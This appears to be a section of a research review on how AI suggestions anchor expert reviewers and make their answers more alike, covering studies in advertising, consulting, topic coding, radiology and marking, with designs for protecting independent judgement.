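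Asking people whether they are satisfied with their work is a poor way to check whether their answers have become more alike. In a user study reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), participants who relied heavily on a language model for an essay were about as satisfied with their essays as people who wrote without one, but they rated them as less creative and much less in their own voice. Asking about voice might therefore reveal a change that asking about satisfaction misses.

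### Experts writing advertisements

The most direct evidence of harm to experts comes from advertising. Chen and Chan (2024), in *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, asked experts and non-experts to write advertisement text. Some worked without AI, while others used a language model either as a "ghostwriter", which did most of the writing, or as a "sounding board", which gave feedback on their own text. The researchers measured quality by how many clicks each advertisement got on major social media platforms.

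The ghostwriter brought no significant benefit, and experts did worse with it than without it. Chen and Chan's analysis of the texts suggests that the model's draft anchored the writers, which led to weaker advertisements. Kalman and Wan (2026) add in *Harnessing Abundance*, a conceptual paper on working with generative AI, that ghostwriting was associated with greater similarity among the texts.

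The clicks are good evidence because they don't depend on judges who might share the writers' tastes. The harm is more certain than its explanation, because the experimenters decided who got a ghostwriter but not how closely each person stuck to its draft. Writers with few ideas that day might have kept more of the draft and also written a worse advertisement.

The sounding board, by contrast, improved the non-experts' advertisements and brought their texts closer in meaning to the experts'. A check that measured only similarity would not have shown that this convergence came with better work. The experts' loss came from starting with the model's text instead of their own.

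Other research suggests that AI drafts do not always make experts' work worse. Kalman and Wan cite a 2024 study by Jia and colleagues in which more skilled employees gained more creativity from AI than less skilled ones. NYU Stern, a business school, summarises experiments in which visual advertisements made entirely by AI attracted up to 19% more clicks than those made by human experts. When the AI's version is better than the expert's, staying close to it does not lower the quality of the work.

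Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, also found gains. They had 2,234 people, who were not selected as experts, make advertisements for a think tank, each working with either another person or an AI agent. The teams with an AI agent produced 50% more advertisements per worker, with better text but worse images. These results concern the quality of individual advertisements, but a company that runs twenty of them may also care whether they are alike, since twenty versions of one idea will all fail if that idea is wrong.

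### Consultants with better but more similar ideas

The largest experiment with working professionals also found that AI improved quality but reduced variety. Kalman and Wan describe a 2023 study in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to prompt it. On 18 creative and analytical tasks, such as generating ideas and dividing a market into segments, consultants with AI produced work over 40% better than the control group's. Below-average performers improved by 43% and top performers by 17%. But the ideas of those who used AI were more alike, according to an analysis of their meaning.

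This trade-off benefits a client who needs one good idea from one consultant. A firm that asks ten consultants, hoping for ten different approaches, will get better ideas but fewer distinct ones. It may not notice, because each consultant's ideas look good by themselves.

The consultants also did a business case that required them to combine interviews with figures in a spreadsheet, which was beyond GPT-4's abilities at the time. Compared with consultants without AI, those with GPT-4 alone were 13% less likely to reach the right answer, and those who had also had the training were 24% less likely. They relied too much on wrong AI answers, so the same group of professionals showed both over-reliance and more similar answers, though on different tasks.

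Kalman and Wan suggest that answers become more alike because generative AI produces more ideas than people have time to evaluate. People with too many options tend to take the first plausible one or the one that is easiest to justify, and these are often the AI's most typical outputs. Kalman and Wan did not test this explanation, but it fits the model of users who accept a default because correcting it takes effort.

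### Policy experts sorting interviews

In some studies, experts sort documents by topic, which is closer to a reviewer's work. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four specialists in international policy, one of them an expert on India, analysed interviews of about an hour each with people who shape India's AI policy.

The experts first listed the topics in four interviews. Two worked without AI help, while the other two received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4 and a transcript it had labelled. The unaided pair ended with a joint list of 27 topics and the aided pair with 12. The aided experts mostly merged or deleted the model's topics and seldom added their own.

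Much of the gap between 27 and 12 topics arose when each pair combined its lists. Individually, the unaided experts had found 14 and 21 topics, and the aided experts 14 and 12. The unaided pair had 8 topics in common and kept all 27 that they had found between them. The aided pair had 6 in common and cut their 20 different topics to 12. Before combining their lists, the experts in each pair were equally alike, with about 30% of their topics in common. The experiment shows that aided experts stayed close to the AI's list, but it doesn't show that they became more like each other.

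All four experts then met and agreed on a final list of 20 topics. Five of these were missing from the AI's list in any form: civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, policing and surveillance, and academia. Most took up little of the interviews, though civil society advocacy accounted for 16.4% of coverage in the first set. Note-takers recorded that the experts firmly defended including policing and surveillance, a topic that might not have come up if all four had started with the AI's list.

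In the next stage, each expert assigned the 20 agreed topics to the paragraphs of two new interviews, one while seeing the AI's labels and one without seeing them. The table shows each expert's agreement with the AI as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Expert | Agreement with AI, unaided | Agreement with AI, aided | Words per minute, unaided | Words per minute, aided |
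|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 110 | 130 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 92 | 215 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 87 | 330 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.84 | Left out | Left out |
| Average | 0.44 | 0.72 | 96 | 225 |

On average, the experts worked more than twice as fast with the suggestions and agreed with the AI much more. Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions anchored them. All four experts changed in the same direction, but the size of the average change depends heavily on expert 4, who worked with constant interruptions. Without that person, average agreement rises from 0.49 to 0.67. Expert 3 worked nearly four times as fast with the suggestions but agreed with the AI barely more than before. The researchers report a tiny p-value, but they calculated it from paragraphs, and the study had only four experts.

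Of the listed comparisons, this stage measured only distance to the AI's answer. Each interview had one aided expert and one unaided expert, so nobody can tell whether two aided experts would have agreed more closely with each other. There was also no independent right answer to check the labels against. The suggestions may have led experts to accept labels that didn't fit, or reminded them of topics they would have overlooked, and both would increase agreement with the AI.

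### Analysts sorting school plans

A follow-up with a better design did measure agreement between people. In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) asked six analysts, whom they treat as experts, to find topics in school improvement plans written by Missouri head teachers. Two worked alone, two saw the AI's list of 8 topics, and two saw the list with a warning that it might anchor them.

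The unaided pair listed 15 topics, 4 of which matched the AI's. The aided pair listed 8, with 3 matches, and the warned pair listed 11, with 7 matches. Two people per condition are too few to show that a warning backfires, but there is no sign that it helped. The six analysts then agreed on 13 topics, 5 of which, including attendance and classroom environment, were not on the AI's list. They rejected two of the AI's topics, "education" and "school improvement planning", as too broad for sorting school improvement plans.

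All six then applied the 13 topics to new plans under each of the three conditions.

| | Unaided | With AI | With AI and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Agreement between analysts (kappa) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Words per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

The second row is direct evidence of convergence, since analysts who had seen the same suggestions agreed more with each other. Everyone worked unaided first, then with AI, then with the warning, so practice may explain part of the increase in agreement. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because agreement did not increase further in the last condition.

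Akter and colleagues also tested whether AI changed how often analysts found each of the 13 topics, and detected no significant difference for any of them. They take this as a sign that the analysts did not rely on the AI too heavily. But the test can't rule out convergence, because the AI could have made analysts agree on where a topic appears without changing how often they report it. For example, if two analysts each find attendance in 10 of 36 passages, they may have chosen the same 10 or two entirely different sets.

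The analysts took about as long to draw up their topics with the AI's list (382 seconds per plan) as without it (384 seconds). The warned pair was about two minutes faster than the unaided pair, but this difference could easily be chance. Akter and colleagues suggest that the analysts spent the time they saved on checking the suggestions. An organisation can't count on gaining as much speed as the policy experts did.

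In both studies, a discussion that included unaided experts recovered topics the AI had missed. The aided pairs had already discussed their topics among themselves, but ended up with shorter lists than the unaided pairs. The recovery may therefore have depended on including people who had never seen the AI's list.

### What only the human gets right

Agreement matters less if experts still correct the AI where it is wrong. Fügener and colleagues use the term "unique human knowledge" for what a person gets right and the AI gets wrong. The reviewer in the earlier example faced 20 wrong suggestions. Her unique human knowledge was 15 of those cases when she worked alone and 9 after she had seen the suggestions.

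Fügener and colleagues used a mathematical model, image classification experiments and a simulation to study how AI advice affects unique human knowledge. People who received advice became more accurate, but their answers grew more alike and their unique knowledge shrank. The researchers compare these people to the Borg, the *Star Trek* cyborgs who perform well but have no individuality.

A made-up example shows how individuals can improve while a group gets worse. An AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Each person working alone has a 70% chance of being right on any question. With the AI's advice, that chance rises to 90% where the AI is right and falls to 40% where it is wrong. Nine people then vote on each question, and their errors are unrelated apart from the effect of the advice.

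| Right answers | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person, on the 80 questions the AI gets right | 56 | 72 |
| One person, on the 20 questions the AI gets wrong | 14 | 8 |
| One person, in total | 70 | 80 |
| Majority of nine, on the 80 questions the AI gets right | 72 | 80 |
| Majority of nine, on the 20 questions the AI gets wrong | 18 | 5 |
| Majority of nine, in total | 90 | 85 |

With AI, each person gets ten more answers right, but the majority vote gets five fewer right. On the questions the AI gets wrong, each person is now right less than half the time, so the majority is usually wrong, and adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. A very large group would score nearly 100 without AI and only about 80 with it, the same as the AI alone.

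The loss is also clear if the organisation needs only one person to catch the AI's error. On a question the AI gets wrong, the chance that none of three people has the right answer rises from 2.7% (0.3³) without advice to 21.6% (0.6³) with it.

Groups with AI advice also did worse in a simulation by Fügener and colleagues, but the simulation combined people's answers by calculation. The group members did not discuss cases as the policy experts did, and discussion might bring out a minority view that would lose a vote. The researchers also found that remedies such as personalised advice could preserve both individual accuracy and the benefit of pooling answers.

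The participants were not specialists in what they classified, and the AI was an image classifier that predates today's language models. Specialists probably start with more unique knowledge, so they have more to lose. They may also keep more of it, as the more experienced groups usually did in the experiments with wrong suggestions. The effect could therefore be much larger or smaller for specialists. The measure can be used in any review where the right answers are known, and it uses the same data as the catch rate.

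A fall in unique human knowledge can still leave someone who works alone better off. The person in the table loses 6 answers that only a human would have got right but gains 16 correct answers elsewhere. The fall becomes a problem when an organisation pools several people's answers or pays reviewers specifically to find what the AI missed.

### The 2026 meta-analysis

A larger body of research measures similarity in creative work. In an online experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*) gave some short-story writers ideas from a language model. According to Kalman and Wan, individual creativity rose, but the stories became less diverse as a group. The participants were online writers, not professional authors.

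de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 19 studies of this kind, with 61 effect sizes. To qualify, a study had to compare people working with generative AI to people working without it. Most measured similarity by converting texts into coordinates that represent their meaning and calculating how close together they were. In others, human experts rated the variety of meanings.

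The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a small average effect (d = 0.334), so similarity was about a third of a standard deviation higher with AI. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score from the AI group would be higher than one from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. The researchers found no sign that the effect was due to journals favouring positive results, and it remained when they varied the analysis.

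The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in very open tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that the researchers found no strong evidence of differences among open tasks, writing and visual art. Reviewers usually work on defined problems, so the average over all tasks may understate the effect on reviews. But none of these categories is the same as checking a diagnosis or marking an essay.

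The published summaries don't separate experts from novices or give the share of expert samples, so the figure of 0.334 shouldn't serve as an estimate for experts. Familiarity with the field might give experts more alternatives to the AI's ideas, or it might make them quicker to recognise a conventional idea as acceptable.

A few of the 19 studies gave people a new creative task after they had stopped using AI, and the similarity carried over. De Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary. They also compare the overall effect to fixation, in which a recently seen example limits a person's later ideas. If fixation explains the carry-over, it may fade within hours or days, as memory of the example fades. A lasting change in how someone thinks would still appear after a longer gap and on problems unrelated to the ones the AI helped with.

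The researchers also compared essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, and found a small but significant fall in diversity. This suggests the effect also occurs outside laboratories, although this finding too is based on only a few studies.

Different chatbots give similar answers in creative work, just as they made similar errors in forecasting. Dolan describes an experiment in which Wenger and Kenett gave 102 people and 22 chatbots the same tests of verbal creativity. A typical chatbot did at least as well as the average person, but the chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's. When the researchers made the output more random to add variety, the chatbots began to produce nonsense.

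### How strong the case for drift is

These studies provide fairly good support for the modest claim that people who see the same AI suggestion tend to give more similar answers while using it. The table shows how much of the evidence comes from experts and which comparisons each study made.

| Study | Who took part | What changed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Chan | Experts and non-experts in advertising | Experts' quality fell when the AI wrote the draft, and texts became more similar |
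| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 758 professional consultants | Quality rose and ideas became more similar |
| Choi and colleagues | 4 policy experts | Answers moved closer to the AI's |
| Akter and colleagues | 6 analysts | Answers moved closer to the AI's and to each other |
| Fügener and colleagues | People without specialist knowledge | Accuracy rose, answers converged and unique human knowledge fell |
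| de Rooij and Biskjaer | Participants in 19 studies, experts not separated | Creative work became slightly more similar |

"Drift" implies more than this, because it means that experts' own judgement changes over months or years, so that even their unaided answers become more ordinary. Apart from the preliminary evidence of carry-over, these studies compare work done with AI to work done without it, mostly in single sessions. A pathologist whose estimates move toward the AI's while using it may still judge as independently as before when the software is unavailable.

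Broader claims need the same caution. Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike* reports that chatbots are standardising how people speak, write and think, but its source is an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that argues for this conclusion without testing it experimentally.

There is also less evidence that experts' answers move toward the middle than that they move toward each other. The two studies of document sorting come closest to showing it. The AI's topics were broader than the experts' own, and it missed several that were specific to the material. Experts who worked from its list could therefore lose the unusual findings and keep the general ones. But neither study rated cases on a scale from weak to strong, so neither could test whether experts' ratings moved toward the middle. The evidence that AI ratings are too close to the middle comes from models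 working alone.

Text similarity is also an unreliable measure of agreement. Two referees can describe the same flaws in similar language but disagree on whether to publish a paper, or agree completely in very different words. To check whether experts' judgements have become more alike, an organisation should compare their verdicts, scores and the problems each expert identified, and treat similar wording as weaker evidence.

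Experts' answers can also become more alike without losing anything valuable. When one marker is generous and another harsh, students with equally good essays get different marks by luck, so a suggestion that brings the markers closer together makes the marking fairer. Experts also need a good reason to depart from a well-tested standard answer. In the trial of treatment plans described earlier, more of the plans followed medical guidelines after the doctors had seen the AI's recommendation. The plans probably became more alike as well, which was the purpose of the recommendation.

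Convergence is most concerning when experts' answers also get worse, as the advertising experts' did, or when experts begin to miss questions that only they would have got right. It is also concerning when an organisation consults several experts to get independent opinions. Even a small increase in similarity is then a problem, because the organisation has fewer independent opinions than it believes.

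### What a study over time would have to show

To show drift, researchers would have to test the same experts repeatedly without AI. They could give each expert a set of cases before they start using the system, and comparable sets every few months afterwards. If the AI is changing how experts judge, their answers on these tests should become more alike and move closer to what the AI would have suggested.

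The study also needs a comparison group that works without the system, because experts' answers may also become more alike when they attend the same training, read the same guidelines or discuss cases with each other. If the standard deviation among markers on the same essay falls from 8 marks to 6 in the group with AI and from 8 to 7 in the group without, only about 1 mark of the fall is attributable to the AI. An organisation that introduces a system one department at a time can choose the order at random and use the departments still waiting as its comparison group.

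Detecting such changes takes many cases. If ten experts mark a single essay, the estimated standard deviation of their marks is typically off by about 24%, which is too imprecise to detect a fall from 8 to 7. With 40 essays, the error shrinks to about 4%, provided the experts' deviations on different essays are unrelated. Some markers are consistently generous, so the actual error would be larger.

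The study also has to measure accuracy. If unaided answers become more alike and more accurate, the experts have probably learned from the system. If the answers become more alike but no more accurate, or if the experts now miss cases that they used to get right and the AI gets wrong, their judgement has deteriorated. Testing the experts again some months after they stop using the system would show whether the change lasts.

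Researchers can study longer periods using records of past work, but they can answer only a narrower question. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examines 44 years of papers from CHI, a research conference on how people use computers, before and after the arrival of language models. Experts wrote these papers as part of their real work, which single-session experiments can rarely capture. But the field's topics, contributors and reviewers also changed over those years, and there is no comparison group of researchers who certainly had no access to AI. A change in published writing also can't show whether the researchers would now think differently if they worked alone.

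An organisation that already uses an AI system may have no baseline from before the system was introduced, but it can still withhold suggestions on a random share of cases. If the unaided answers stay as varied as they were when the checks began, but the aided answers are more alike than the unaided ones, the suggestions are reducing the variety without detectably changing the experts themselves. The organisation can then restore the variety by changing when experts see a suggestion. If the unaided answers are also becoming more alike, changing the timing may not be enough.

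## Arranging the review so that experts use their own judgement

If an organisation's experts abandon right answers, or their answers become too similar, it can change when reviewers see an AI suggestion, what form the suggestion takes, which cases come without one, how many AI systems provide suggestions, and how reviewers prepare. Most experiments on these choices used lay people, and several measures that protected people from wrong suggestions also made them use fewer right ones.

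### Answering before seeing the suggestion

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared showing AI predictions before and after experts gave their own answers. They tested 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and said which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw a real AI system's predictions together with each X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional answers first and could revise them after seeing the predictions. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of the 10 to 13 specialists who had labelled the image.

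| | Saw the AI at once | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Agreement between radiologists (kappa) | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on less disputed findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on less disputed findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's suggestion followed it less and agreed less with each other, so this order seems to protect against both over-reliance and convergence. It did not make them more accurate overall. On the less disputed findings, their accuracy was 2 points lower where the AI was right and 4 points higher where it was wrong. At those rates, answering first improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, and this system was wrong on 6% of all findings. The differences are small for a study of 19 people, though,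 and the researchers balanced the two groups by experience, so the groups may still have differed in other ways.

Answering first took no more time, at about 190 seconds per image in both groups. But the radiologists who answered first found the AI less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

The radiologists also revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. Judging from the rounded accuracy figures, the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. A recorded first answer can therefore become an anchor itself, although some radiologists may simply have been sure of what they saw.

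The evidence from lay people is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues describe three earlier experiments. Asking people to answer before seeing the advice slightly improved predictions in one, made no detectable difference in another, and reduced reliance on wrong advice in the third. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of consumer reviews influenced readers most when they came before the reviews. Readers who saw the summary afterwards often did not revise their opinion.

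Answering first makes most sense when an organisation needs several independent opinions, or when the AI makes many mistakes that its experts can recognise. If the AI is far more accurate than the reviewers, answering first may lower the number of right answers.

### Giving disagreements to a second person

Reviewers who rarely revise their answers do less harm if someone else settles their disagreements with the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. One person and the AI answer a yes-or-no question separately. Their answer stands if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't.

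The researchers combined answers that people had given without AI in ten datasets from earlier experiments, four of them medical, instead of running a new trial. The tree was on average 4.5 percentage points more accurate than people who had received AI advice (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3). In the five datasets that allowed a comparison by skill, its advantage was 8.0 points for the least accurate third of people and 1.9 points for the most accurate third.

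The average hides a serious weakness, which appears in the cases where the first person and the AI disagreed:

| | The first person sees the AI's advice | A second person decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: final answer also right | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: final answer right | 80% | 47% |

The tree made much better use of the AI's right answers but caught fewer of its errors, because the second person often got the same cases wrong. The tree performed better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. An organisation that employs reviewers mainly to catch rare, dangerous errors might prefer the other arrangement.

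If h is each person's accuracy, a is the AI's, and all errors are unrelated, the tree's accuracy is:

h × a + h² × (1 − a) + h × (1 − h) × a

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with her, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. If people are right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, the tree is right 92.8% of the time, more often than either alone. But if second persons decide as they did in the table, the tree is right only 88.5% of the time, less often than the AI alone. On the same basis, advice would give 84.5%.

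The tree also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and nobody checks an answer when the first person and the AI make the same mistake. The extra work is easier to justify if the second person is one of the most skilled. When one of them settled disagreements between the AI and someone from the least accurate third, accuracy was 17 points higher than when that person received AI advice.

### Drafts, comments, predictions and explanations

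In the advertising experiment described earlier, experts did worse when a language model wrote the draft, while non-experts improved when it commented on their own text. When the AI comments instead of drafting, people have to write something first, so experts put their own approach on the page before the AI can influence it. Novices may gain more from the comments themselves, which can point out things they didn't know to look for. However, everyone has to do the initial work, which takes up much of the time an AI draft would have saved.

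With a diagnosis or a mark, the choice is usually whether to show the AI's prediction alone or with an explanation. An expert can compare the prediction with her own reasons, but a novice may have none. The skin-disease study showed that written explanations can persuade lay people of a wrong answer as well as a right one. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that a persuasive explanation may also give people unjustified confidence if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

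Explanations don't reliably help experts either. In data that Berger and colleagues re-analysed, dermatologists were no more accurate when AI advice came with explanations, whereas the other dermatologists mentioned earlier gained about 3 points. Explanations are worth the time they take to read only if a test on the organisation's own reviewers shows that they help people tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

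A review can also show several candidate answers or break the task into parts. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested both on 122 difficult items, 46 of which the AI had answered correctly. Seeing the AI's top two answers made people much more accurate on those 46 but brought no meaningful gain on the other 76. This gap between the two groups of items did not appear when people instead answered smaller questions without seeing the AI's answers. Splitting a task takes preparation, but it may suit novices who can judge a specific feature but not yet the whole case.

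### When the AI declines to answer

An AI system can also withhold some of its suggestions. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how this affects people's use of the suggestions they do receive. In a preregistered experiment, 455 online participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good.

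Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. One group always received advice. The other group learned that the AI would advise selectively, and on two of the first six decisions the AI displayed only "No advice available." Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people adopted it.

| Self-rated financial skill | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
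|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated, 115 people | 38.2% accepted | 53.3% accepted |
| Everyone else, 340 people | 73.4% accepted | 68.1% accepted |

People who considered themselves skilled accepted more advice from the AI that sometimes declined to give it. The others accepted slightly less, but that decrease could be due to chance. Participants' actual accuracy did not predict how they responded, so the result is about people who consider themselves experts and may not apply to actual experts.

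Having the AI sometimes decline to advise seems to have prevented a fall in acceptance of its advice more than it raised acceptance. Among self-rated experts whose first choice was wrong, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the session when the AI always advised, and rose from 61% to 67% when it sometimes declined. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own judgement, and the self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes declined. But in their own analysis, mental effort accounts for only 2.3 points of the total 15-point difference, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

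All the advice in the experiment was right, so accepting more of it could do no harm. An organisation can't tell from this whether its experts would also accept more wrong suggestions. The AI also withheld advice at random, whereas a real system would withhold it when its confidence was low. That would make the remaining suggestions more reliable, and it fits the earlier finding that radiologists judged uncertain cases best without seeing the AI's prediction. But reviewers would then get no help with cases that are probably hard, which matters most for novices. The system should also show explicitly that it has withheld a suggestion, because a reviewer might take a blank screen to mean that the AI found nothing wrong.

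### Several AI systems, or different advice for each person

*More Isn't Always Better* tested whether people do better with advice from several AIs. In its first experiment, 260 Japanese crowdworkers saw advice from one, three or five AIs, each right on exactly 70% of cases. The crowdworkers, none of whom were selected as experts, predicted whether people earned over $50,000, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters would want to meet again.

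Three AIs raised average accuracy on the income task from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on the dating task from 64% to 68%. The number of AIs made no detectable difference on the reoffending task. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

The level of agreement among the AIs had a much larger effect. The table shows how often people with three AIs kept a correct first answer when the majority was wrong, and how often they switched from a wrong first answer to the majority's correct one.

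| Task | Kept a right answer: AIs unanimous | Kept a right answer: AIs split | Adopted a right answer: AIs unanimous | Adopted a right answer: AIs split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

A dissenting AI made people less likely to follow a wrong majority, but it also made them miss more right answers. When five AIs split three to two, people became less confident but not significantly more accurate.

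Reviewers can reasonably give more weight to a unanimous panel if its members judge independently. But these AIs had learned from the same data, and commercial language models also share many errors. An organisation that shows three similar models side by side may make their answer more persuasive while adding little new evidence. If it uses a panel at all, three dissimilar systems are a better starting point than five, and reviewers should see any dissenting opinion and the reason for it.

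Personalised advice is meant to help each person without making everyone's answers alike, and it did both well in the work by Fügener and colleagues described earlier. AlphaGalileo's press release *AI Recommendations* describes experiments with over 1,000 online participants, in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos used reinforcement learning (a method that improves a system's choices through feedback) to adapt AI support to how people process advice. This improved joint performance more than other kinds of support did. The result doesn't show that people's answers stayed varied, so an organisation should measure that separately.

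An easier way to preserve variety is to show each suggestion to only some of the reviewers. In the earlier example of nine people voting on 100 questions, the majority was right on 90 without AI and on 85 when everyone had advice. If three of the nine, chosen afresh for each question, see the advice, the majority is right on about 92, because the other six can outvote a wrong suggestion. However, the average person then gets only about 73 right, compared with 80 if everyone has advice, so this suits only groups that pool their answers.

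### Training, warnings and forced reflection

The evidence for training people in how AI works is weak, although such training is popular. The trial of AI-trained doctors in Pakistan had no untrained group, so it can't show whether their course helped. A general warning about anchoring produced no clear benefit in the small experiment with school plans, but accuracy ratings for individual recommendations helped doctors in another trial. Reviewers can use a warning about a particular case to decide where to look, which they can't do with a general warning.

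Other measures force people to slow down. Fogliato and colleagues describe experiments that offered AI advice only on request or after a delay. These measures reduced reliance on the AI and improved performance, but people took longer.

The experiments by Rastogi and colleagues that Collins criticises tested the effect of time more directly. In the first, workers had 10 to 25 seconds per case, and those with the most time followed fewer wrong predictions, though the effect was barely significant. In the second, some workers got extra time when the AI was unsure. This did not noticeably improve their overall performance, because if they followed fewer wrong predictions, they also followed fewer right ones.

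An organisation that adds a compulsory pause or a tick-box should therefore check how it affects reviewers' handling of correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. Asking reviewers what in the case supports their answer, and what would count against it, is probably more useful than making them wait, but it takes longer and should be tested in the same way.

### A worked arrangement for a marking team

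Suppose a university department has six markers who each mark 150 essays a year, and an AI system that comments on every essay and suggests a mark out of 100. The department should treat the arrangement below as a trial, because researchers mostly tested its measures separately, and Berger and colleagues tested second opinions on yes-or-no questions rather than on marks.

All six markers know the subject. The department gives each of them old essays to mark without AI, and the two whose marks are most accurate also act as second markers. Each new essay then goes through four steps:

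1. The marker records a mark and a short reason, which the software locks.
2. On three essays in four, chosen at random, she then sees the AI's comments and suggested mark. On the rest, she sees nothing.
3. She keeps or changes her mark and gives a reason either way, so that agreeing with the AI is not the easier option.
4. If her first mark and the AI's are at least 10 apart, a second marker who has seen neither also marks the essay. The two markers then discuss it and agree on a final mark.

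The random quarter in step 2 gives markers a reason to take their first mark seriously, since it may be the only one they give. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used a similar design, in which clinicians received AI advice on three of four cases, chosen at random. Step 4 uses the first mark because a revised mark may already have moved close enough to the AI's to avoid the check.

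To test the review, the department mixes 28 old essays into each marker's work over the year. Several experienced markers have already marked these essays independently and then agreed on the right marks. The software always shows a suggestion for them, which is right for 14 essays and at least 10 marks too high or too low for the other 14, in ways that resemble the system's real mistakes. The test doesn't affect any student's result. The department tells the markers that it has deliberately altered about one suggestion in ten.

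The six markers see 84 planted errors between them. A first mark counts as right if it is within 5 of the agreed mark. If three-quarters of their first marks on these errors are right, the markers have 63 chances to catch an error, which is about enough to estimate a rough catch rate for the team. A right suggestion could correct a wrong first mark in only about 21 cases, so the figure for under-reliance could easily be off by 20 points.

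Ordinary marking takes 300 hours at 20 minutes an essay. The old essays add 56 hours, and second marking adds another 60 if one essay in five needs it, not counting time for discussion. A department that can't spare this much time could spread the old essays over two years.

| What the records show | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Markers often give up right first marks after planted errors | Over-reliance | Show the AI's comments without its mark, and have second markers check more essays |
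| Markers often keep wrong first marks after right suggestions | Under-reliance | Show markers how often their overrides were right, and withhold suggestions the AI is unsure of |
| Final marks for the same essay are closer together than first marks, but no more accurate | Convergence | Show each suggestion to only some markers, or hide the mark |
| Strong essays lose marks and weak ones gain them after markers see the AI's suggestion | Compression | Correct the AI's scale, or hide its mark on essays that markers first placed near either end |
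| First marks become more alike over the year, but no more accurate | Possible drift | Withdraw suggestions from half the markers for a term and compare the two groups |

Suppose the standard deviation of the six markers' marks on an old essay falls from 7 to 4 after they see the suggestion. If their average error also falls, from 5 marks to 3, the suggestions are making the marking more accurate and the department can keep them. If the error stays at 5, the markers agree more without being more accurate, and the department should hide the AI's mark. It should make one change at a time and repeat the test with different old essays, since markers may remember the first set.

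A diagnostic team can use the same steps with findings in place of marks. A second reading should be automatic when the doctor and the AI disagree, because the veterinary radiologists who gave their own answer first were less inclined to ask for one. The planted errors should include missed abnormalities as well as false alarms. When a patient can't wait for a second reader, the first doctor decides, and the second reads the case afterwards.
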